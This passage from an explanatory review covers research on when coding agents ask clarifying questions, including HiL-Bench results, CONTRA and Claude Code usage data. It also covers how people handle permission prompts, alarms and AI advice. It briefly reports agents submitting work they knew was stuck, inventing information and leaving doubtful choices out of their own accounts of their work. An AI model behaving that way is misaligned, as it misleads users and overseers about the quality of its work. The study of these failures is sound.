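These experiments suggest that a list helps when the top answer is likely to be wrong and the list is short enough to read. Even then, people may choose the wrong item, as they often did with GPT-5-mini's two candidate answers. The robot's owner has an easier task than these participants, because someone who wants soup heated in the plastic bowl will rarely choose the metal one, whereas someone naming a blurred object may not recognize the right label. Offering choices should therefore work better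 when a system is unsure what a person wants than when it is unsure whether an answer is correct, though none of these studies compared the two.

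## Coding agents that decide when to ask

A robot that can't tell which bowl to use can ask before it moves. A coding agent, which reads files, writes programs and runs them, may make dozens of choices that its user never thought to specify, and many come up only after it has started work. To ask about one, the agent must first notice that it is guessing.

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, tested whether agents notice gaps in their instructions and materials. They started with 300 tasks that leading models could mostly solve, half of them programming tasks and half questions to answer from a database. They then planted 1,131 gaps, three to five per task.

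| Kind of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | Count the "quick pit stops", with no time given for "quick" |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | Include "countries in the Middle East", which users define differently |
| Contradiction | 22% | Report on northern California schools, but name southern ones |

Every gap had one right answer, which the researchers kept in a hidden list. They rejected gaps that a programmer could fill by habit, such as how many times to retry a failed request (usually three). They kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time when they couldn't ask questions.

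At any point, agents could send a question to a simulated human, played by another language model with access to the list. If the question matched a gap, the agent received the answer. Otherwise it received the reply "irrelevant question".

### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent asked to find overcrowded schools may not realize the request is unclear until it opens the database and finds nothing that records or defines overcrowding. To check how many gaps an agent can find only by looking at the database, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. The share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Contradictions were the least affected, since both conflicting statements often appear in the request itself.

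Agents seem to do much better when the gap is visible from the start. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) removed details from short, self-contained programming problems, and the best agent recovered 95% of the missing technical details over a conversation. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast suggests that gaps are harder to notice in the middle of a job than in a short request.

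This makes the questions hard to time. Users would probably prefer to answer everything at the start and then leave the agent to work, but the agent can see few of the gaps then. The agent could read the files and the database first and ask its questions before writing anything, although some gaps will still appear only when the program runs.

### Too few questions, or badly aimed ones

An agent could find most gaps by asking about everything, so the benchmark's score combines two measures. Precision is the share of questions that were relevant to a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent resolved. The score, called Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

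2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so it scores

2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%.

An ordinary average would give it 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

The next table shows how four models did. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

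| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 1.0 | 55% | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 1.7 | 54% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 58% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | | |
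| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 1.5 | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 1.8 | 52% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 4.7 | 26% | 35% | 30% |

The models solved 67% to 91% of the tasks when they had full information, but 1% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask.

The drop is steep partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If Claude had a 61% chance of resolving each gap in a database task, independently of the others, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task on 0.61⁴, or 14%, of attempts. With three attempts, it would succeed at least once on about 36% of tasks, close to its actual 39%. In ordinary work, an agent that resolved three of four gaps would leave its user one thing to correct, which is much better than a complete failure if the user notices the error.

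The two GPT models mostly failed by not asking. They asked fewer than two questions per task, although more than half of those were relevant. For example, when GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. Gemini asked many more questions about the databases, but most were too broad or didn't address the missing information. Claude did best on the database tasks. It asked about as often on the programming tasks, but only a quarter of those were relevant.

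Some of the "irrelevant" questions might have worked with a real colleague. The simulated human rejected questions that were too general, and it filled only one gap at a time even if a question covered two. A person would often fill both, or ask what the agent meant.

*HiL-Bench*, a research summary by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), also reports that Claude often recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This happened in 9 of 20 "alignment failures" (45%), all from database runs in which Claude had no way to ask. Alignment failures are cases in which an agent pursues the wrong goal, invents information or submits work it has reason to think is wrong. When Claude could ask, the count was 8 out of 20, compared with 12 out of 34 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 11 out of 35 for Gemini. These numbers are too small to show that the problem is specific to Claude. An agent that knows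 it is stuck could at least say so when it submits its work.

### Training, instructions and newer models

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller open model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, to ask better questions. They gave it 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, they added up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. Its Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% on new database tasks and from 4% to 21% on new programming tasks. The share of tasks it solved rose from 11% to 24% for database tasks and from 1% to 7% for programming tasks. Training on either kind of task also improved its questions on the other kind, but by less.

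These rewards encourage a lot of questions. If a question has a chance p of finding a gap, its immediate reward is positive when

0.3 × p > 0.1 × (1 − p),

or when p is above 25%. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds another 0.25 points at the end, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. An agent trained this way could find it worthwhile to ask five questions of which four are useless. A developer whose users are busy would want a larger penalty, in line with Horvitz's rule that a question should save more than it costs.

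Newer models do far better on the benchmark. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77% and Grok 4.7 scored 76%, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures appear to be the share of all tasks solved. Opus 4.6 and several other older models score higher on the leaderboard than in the original study, where Opus 4.6 solved 24% overall, so the conditions have probably changed.

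An agent can hardly solve so many tasks without resolving most of the gaps, so failing to ask is no longer the near-universal problem it was in the spring. Some of the gain could come from training on the 200 tasks that Scale has made public. The share of tasks solved also doesn't measure how many needless questions an agent asked.

The product built around a model also affects whether it asks questions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran commercial coding agents in May on tasks from the benchmark. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of them and Anthropic's Claude Code 3%. Both had a built-in way to ask questions but seldom used it. Some products discouraged or blocked questions once the agent moved from planning to writing code, which is when many of the gaps appear.

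The researchers then gave the agents detailed instructions on asking questions and a new tool for doing so. Codex rose to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7, after the researchers told it that it "MUST ask" and would fail otherwise. Claude Code reached only 15%. It responded better to a rule against inferring answers from existing code, because it had been using such inferences as a reason not to ask.

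Strong instructions like these suit HiL-Bench because every task in it has gaps. The same agent might ask several pointless questions when given a complete request, but HiL-Bench can't measure this.

### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

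Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, where the agent proposes a plan before starting, could affect the figures. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so even an agent that asked at random points would ask more questions on them. Nobody knows where the gaps were in these real tasks, so the analysis can't measure the precision or recall of Claude's questions.

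Anthropic also had Claude classify a sample of the reasons it had stopped:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the 13% of stops clearly resemble the gaps in HiL-Bench. An agent that needs a password isn't unsure what the user wants, and an agent may request approval whether or not it has doubts. The most common stop, a choice between approaches, resembles KnowNo's questions to the robot's owner. Such a question helps if the user understands the difference and cares about it. A user who can't program may have no basis for choosing between two database designs, and would do better with a question about what each one would let them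 do.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Some of these presumably corrected ordinary mistakes, but Claude might have prevented others by asking a question at the right moment.

### Would the answer change the program?

One way to avoid pointless questions is to test what depends on the answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, built a system that does this before it asks. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of names. The system might consider asking whether capital letters matter, then proceed as follows:

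1. It writes down two plausible answers, such as "ignore capitals" and "put capitals first".
2. It drops the question if it has no bearing on what the program must do, or if the request already answers it.
3. It writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs, at least seven of them.
4. It keeps the question if, on at least one input, most of the programs for one answer agree on a result and most of those for the other answer agree on a different one.

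Given "Zoe" and "adam", the first group of programs would put adam first and the second would put Zoe first, so the method keeps the question. It would drop a question about what to call a variable, because the answer wouldn't change the output. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, asks a question when several programs written from the same request produce different outputs, but the outputs may differ only because one program has a bug. Requiring most programs in each group to produce the same output makes it less likely that a bug will prompt a question.

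CONTRA chooses from the remaining questions one at a time, taking the user's earlier answers into account, and asks at most five. Fang and colleagues tested it on 80 complete programming requests and 419 incomplete ones, each of which came with a list of the questions a good agent should ask. The table gives averages over four models.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ask or write code | 42% | 19% | 25% |
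| Have a second agent review whether to ask | 33% | 24% | 27% |
| Ask when programs disagree (ClarifyGPT) | 17% | 28% | 20% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 41% |

CONTRA scored best on every measure, although it still missed most of the listed questions. The program test only partly explains its lead. Of the questions that survived the test, 22% matched the list. Choosing questions one at a time raised this to 45% but lowered recall from 50% to 38%. An answer to one question often makes another unnecessary, so an agent that sends its user a whole list at once will waste some of the user's time.

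In a separate comparison of three coding agents running the same small model, CONTRA asked 21% of the listed questions, OpenHands 8% and Claude Code 6%. CONTRA and Claude Code each asked something on 5% of the complete requests, and OpenHands did so on 32.5%. CONTRA therefore found more gaps than Claude Code and was no more likely to ask when nothing was missing.

The better questions barely improved the finished programs. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA raised recall to 37%, from 15% when the model was simply told to ask, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of correct programs rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. This is probably because the models often guessed what the user wanted, which HiL-Bench was designed to prevent.

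The program test shows that the user's answer could change the program, but not how likely the user is to want the less obvious version. If 95% of users want capitals ignored, the sorting question passes the test but will change the result for only one user in 20. Under Horvitz's rule, the agent would then ask only if the wrong order would do real damage.

Fang and colleagues also made a version for Claude Code that reports doubtful choices after the work is done instead of interrupting it. In their demonstration, a user asks the agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format. The agent turns on every format the software can detect, and the report lists this as a doubtful choice because the user might have wanted only Brotli. Users can decide when to deal with these choices, but undoing one takes longer than answering a question would have.

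On 40 tasks from real projects, 46% of the choices reported with this version came with a description of what the request had left open, what the agent did and what it could have done instead, compared with 3% without it. That gain is unsurprising because the tool is built to report those three things. A more informative result is that 116 of the 262 choices the tool found were missing from the agent's own account of its work.

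### Do questions follow uncertainty?

An agent that asks when it is unsure should ask more often when its confidence is low. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game. A model sees three grids of colored squares and a person's description of one of them, such as "Middle square is dark purple", and has to pick the right grid.

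The researchers first had each model answer every item five times and took the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. They then ran the items again, telling each model to ask a question if it was uncertain. The table covers the same 481 items for both models.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a question | 13% | 24% |
| Confidence, all items | 99% | 91% |
| Confidence, items it asked about | 96% | 87% |
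| Accuracy, all items | 91% | 77% |
| Accuracy, items it asked about | 71% | 78% |

(Confidence and accuracy are from the first run, when the models could not ask.)

GPT-5-mini's questions were only weakly related to its measured confidence but fairly closely related to its mistakes. By these figures, it asked questions on roughly 40% of the items it had got wrong (0.13 × 0.29 / 0.09). It also asked more often when the grids looked alike (17% of items) than on the easiest items (6%). Its decision to ask seems to have reflected information that the confidence measure missed, which isn't surprising when five answers almost always agree.

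Qwen's questions were hardly related to confidence or difficulty. On the full set of items, it was somewhat less accurate where it asked (63%, compared with 71% overall), but it asked about as often on easy items as on hard ones. Only 42% of its questions were about anything that would help identify the grid. Many asked the person to do the model's task, as in "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?"

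One of the researchers answered 116 of Qwen's questions, rewording the description when a question wasn't useful. The model's accuracy on those items fell from 78% to 74%, while its confidence rose slightly. A question helps only if the model can use the reply. Both models are older and smaller than today's leading models, so these results show what can go wrong more than how often it happens now.

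### Answers from real people

Most of these tests use simulated humans. In HiL-Bench, a well-targeted question always gets a complete and correct answer immediately. A real user may misunderstand the question, be away from the computer or not know the answer.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took the last of these problems into account when they trained a small model to ask about incomplete bug reports. They rewarded questions that were useful for fixing the bug and that the person who reported it could answer. That person can usually say what address appears in an error message, but not what state the program's internal cache was in. A coding agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs whether the small model or GPT-5 asked the questions, while the small model asked 3.0 questions on average and GPT-5 asked 5.1. But GPT-5 also simulated the user, and the researchers assumed that a user knows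 whatever was in the original report.

People give less complete answers than simulated users do. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) had 19 people work with AI agents on planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, where the person knew facts the agent didn't. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. People might do better if the agent asked directly about the missing fact instead of proposing a plan. Even so, an agent that scores well with simulated users may need to ask real people a second time.

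## How people respond to permission prompts, plans and test questions

Even a well-chosen question doesn't help if the person answers without reading it. This risk is greatest with a coding agent's permission prompts, which appear even when the agent has no doubt. A programmer may answer dozens or hundreds of them a day, nearly all about harmless commands.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

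Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Many users also stop the prompts from appearing. As of June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

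The 97% approval rate can't show whether people read the prompts before clicking. If 3 of every 100 commands deserved refusal, a user who refused exactly those three would have the same approval rate as one who refused three at random. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many people click without reading, which may well be true.

The figure for plans has the same weakness. A plan contains many choices, and the user may dislike any of them. Sending it back wastes little effort because the work hasn't started, and many rejections may just be requests for a change. People could therefore read plans and commands equally carefully and still reject far more plans. To find out whether people read both equally carefully, researchers would have to plant mistakes in both and count how many mistakes people catch, but Anthropic did this only for commands.

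### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

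With so many testers, chance could have moved the 13.6% by only about two points either way. It is less clear how well the figure describes ordinary users. Anthropic had a reason to present human review as weak, because it was arguing for replacing most permission prompts in its product with an automated check. It gives no examples of the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted file would not have mattered to them. Developers with their own projects at stake would probably look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and that should have made them more careful than usual.

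Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused 3% of them, as users do, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a safe one, and less than twice as likely after 50 prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% may not be entirely due to repetition. Unless the position of the dangerous prompt was random, the testers who saw it late could have differed from those who saw it early, for example by clicking faster and so getting through more prompts. But research on alarms would predict that repetition reduces attention.

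### Alarms that are usually false

Designers of alarms for cockpits and control rooms often make them very sensitive, because a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm. This causes many false alarms. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes how people tend to respond more slowly to alarms, or ignore them completely, when fewer than half are real. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Permission prompts are a much more extreme case, because only about 3% of them concern a command that someone should stop, if users' refusals are any guide.

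One remedy is to have each alert show how likely it is to be correct. To test this, Wiczorek and colleagues had 44 master's students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did subtraction problems to order chemicals while a quality-control system checked 100 containers, about six a minute. When the system gave an alert, they had five seconds to decide, from the alert alone, whether to repair the container. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points for each unnecessary repair or ignored fault.

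All the students received 68 alerts, of which about 29 were real. One group saw only red alarms. The second saw red alarms and yellow warnings, and the third also saw amber warnings. Before the test, everyone practiced on 100 containers with feedback and then learned how often each color was right.

| | Red only | Red and yellow | Red, amber and yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on red alarms | 38 of 68 (43% real) | 16 of 16 (88% real) | 16 of 16 (88% real) |
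| Acted on amber warnings | – | – | 12 of 18 (50% real) |
| Acted on yellow warnings | – | 12 of 52 (29% real) | 1 of 34 (18% real) |
| Unnecessary repairs | about 22 | about 11 | about 9 |
| Real alerts ignored | about 13 | about 12 | about 9 |

(The last two rows are estimates from the other figures. They assume that students couldn't tell real alerts from false ones of the same color.)

The students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with two colors than with one, and fewer still with three, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They did not ignore significantly fewer faults, although ignored faults matter more for safety. An earlier experiment, which Wiczorek and colleagues summarize, also found that people divided their attention by color. They acted on about 70% of plain alarms. When the system distinguished red alarms from warnings, they acted on 99% of the red alarms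 and 31% of the warnings, and ignoring a warning did less harm than ignoring a red alarm.

Ignoring an alarm can be reasonable. In this experiment, a student with only red alarms would have made about 29 mistakes by ignoring them all and 39 by acting on them all. Acting on a little over half led to about 35. Students lost two points for either kind of mistake, so ignoring every alarm was the best policy, and they were, if anything, too responsive.

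Permission prompts differ because approving a harmful command does far more damage than stopping to read a harmless one. Suppose one command in a thousand would destroy ten hours of work, and reading a prompt takes five seconds. Approving without reading loses an average of 36 seconds of work per prompt, so by the cost rule for questions, reading is worthwhile if the user would recognize the danger. But the user reads 999 harmless commands for every harmful one and sees no benefit from reading them.

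A coding agent could grade its prompts in the same way, with a red label for the few commands most likely to do damage. The alarm results suggest that people would look at those and mostly ignore the rest. That would be a problem unless nearly all the dangerous commands were red, and in the two-color group about half the real faults came with a yellow warning.

Students with three colors treated yellow almost like no alert at all, so the system may have helped because they used it as a plain alarm with a stricter threshold, not because it had more levels. Wiczorek and colleagues raise this possibility. If it is right, an agent could get the same benefit by asking less often. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) also found no benefit from a third level when student pilots watched for other aircraft while doing a tracking task. As false alerts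 became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less and did better on the tracking task, presumably because they gave it more attention.

### Having to think before seeing the advice

A designer can make prompts harder to answer thoughtlessly, instead of making them rarer or more informative. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for steps such as checklists that interrupt a doctor's snap judgment.

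The 199 crowd workers looked at photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but in a quarter of the photos it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing a different ingredient. In the three forcing designs, people either made their own choice before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to get it. In two ordinary designs, the advice appeared immediately, and one also showed a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

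| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse on these photos than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. The two ordinary designs also did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the confidence percentage helped.

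Overall accuracy hardly changed, even though people did 19 points better on the quarter of photos where the AI was wrong. They must have done roughly 5 points worse on the others, presumably because they rejected some good advice. At those rates, forcing pays when the AI is wrong on a share q of the photos such that

19 × q > 5 × (1 − q),

or when q is above about 21%. The threshold is approximate because it depends on rounded averages, but it is close to the roughly 26% for first-person hedges in the medical study. If an AI is right 95% of the time, forcing people to think about every answer would probably lower their accuracy.

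People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and willingness to use, but these differences were not significant. The more people trusted a system or wanted to use it, the worse they did when the AI was wrong, which is a greater concern for developers who rely on user ratings.

Buçinca and colleagues also worry that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, only those people improved significantly at the complete task of choosing both the ingredient to remove and its replacement, from 2% to 11% correct. But the other participants gained almost as much at spotting which ingredient to remove, going from 9% to 26%, while those who enjoy hard thinking went from 8% to 29%. Forcing seems to have helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, and the difference arose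 in finding the best replacement.

### Explanations phrased as questions

An AI can also prompt thought by turning its explanation into a question. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023) with 204 people, who judged whether arguments about divisive topics were logically valid. One argument, described in Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you!*, was that violent video games cause aggression because a player had stabbed another after losing a game. The AI asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive, rather than pointing out the faulty generalization itself.

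In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who saw questions recognized flawed arguments significantly more often than people who got no help. They also did better than people who read ordinary explanations from an AI that was always right. The questions made people more inclined to check other sources.

The questions beat the explanations even though the explanations were never wrong. Readers of the explanations could have scored perfectly by agreeing every time, so some of them must have rejected correct advice. People may resist being told that an argument they like is faulty, but accept the same point when they work it out for themselves. If so, the questions reduce underreliance. The study can't show whether they also reduce overreliance, because its AI was never wrong. A misguided question could lead people to a false conclusion that they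 then regard as their own.

A later experiment was less favorable. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question on their own, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time with one of six kinds of extra help. Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw confidence levels for both the AI and themselves, but not in the group that got questions meant to make them reflect. People rated these reflection questions 3.9 for ease and usefulness, compared with 5.4 for written explanations, and trusted the system less.

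Each group had only 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit from the questions. A significant gain in one group but not in another also doesn't prove that the two forms of help differ. The tasks were different too. A question can expose a gap in an argument on the screen, but someone who doesn't know how many carbohydrates a meal contains can't work out the number by reflecting.

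In the same experiment, answering before seeing advice may have done little to protect people from the AI's mistakes. Everyone answered alone first, but when their answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 46% of the time (94 of 203 cases). Chen and colleagues had no group that saw the advice immediately, so the rate might have been even higher if people hadn't answered first.

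### Does answering a question make people more careful?

Answering a clarifying question also takes more than a click, because the person has to read it and choose. But *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had answered such questions checked the result less carefully.

The 180 participants each used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a night in New York. They could see the requirements on the screen throughout and were instructed to compare each answer with them. Before answering, the assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences. One of the three answers met every requirement, and each of the other two broke one. For example, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would install it themselves, then recommended a self-install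 lock that took two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Pointed out the fault | 38% | 30% |

(All the differences except the last are statistically significant.)

Acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct and faulty answers, so the questions didn't help people tell them apart. Some of the increase is harmless, because without questions the assistant had to guess people's preferences, and people had good reason to ask for changes when it guessed wrong. In ordinary use, an assistant that asks would also make fewer mistakes of that kind, a benefit these acceptance rates don't measure.

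A better fit can't explain everything. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty answer unchanged when the fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They also pointed out fewer of the faults in the parts it had asked about (23%, compared with 37% elsewhere). A preference might lead someone to accept a paragraph, but it wouldn't stop them from noticing that two weeks is longer than one. People seem to have taken the assistant's question about installation as evidence that it had dealt with installation properly.

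Zheng and colleagues also provide some of the evidence missing for Claude Code's plans. Their participants accepted at most about half of the faulty proposals, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, which suggests that people may examine a proposal more closely than a command. But each participant judged only three answers and had a list of requirements to check them against, and either could explain the difference.

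### A click, a choice or an answer of one's own

The same click approves every command, so people can get into the habit of approving commands without reading them. A question such as "Will you install the lock yourself?" has no routine reply, so people have to read at least the question. Their answer gives the system information but doesn't help them judge the result. When people have to decide before they see the system's answer, they can compare the two, and a disagreement can reveal a mistake.

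That takes time and some knowledge of the subject. A 30-second wait before each of 50 permission prompts would add 25 minutes to a session, and the effect might weaken with repetition. In the meal experiment, people used each design for only 13 photos. A programmer could say what a cleanup command ought to delete before seeing the command, but someone who can't program would have nothing to compare it with.

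Non-experts can still decide what they want before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose the tenant's assistant has written a letter ending the lease on June 30 and wants to send it. If it asks only "Send this email?", the tenant could easily click yes without checking the date. If the assistant first asks what date the tenant wants to leave, and then shows the date in the letter beside the reply, a mismatch is easy to see. Answering takes a few seconds, and the assistant would need to ask only before sending something as hard to undo as a notice to leave.
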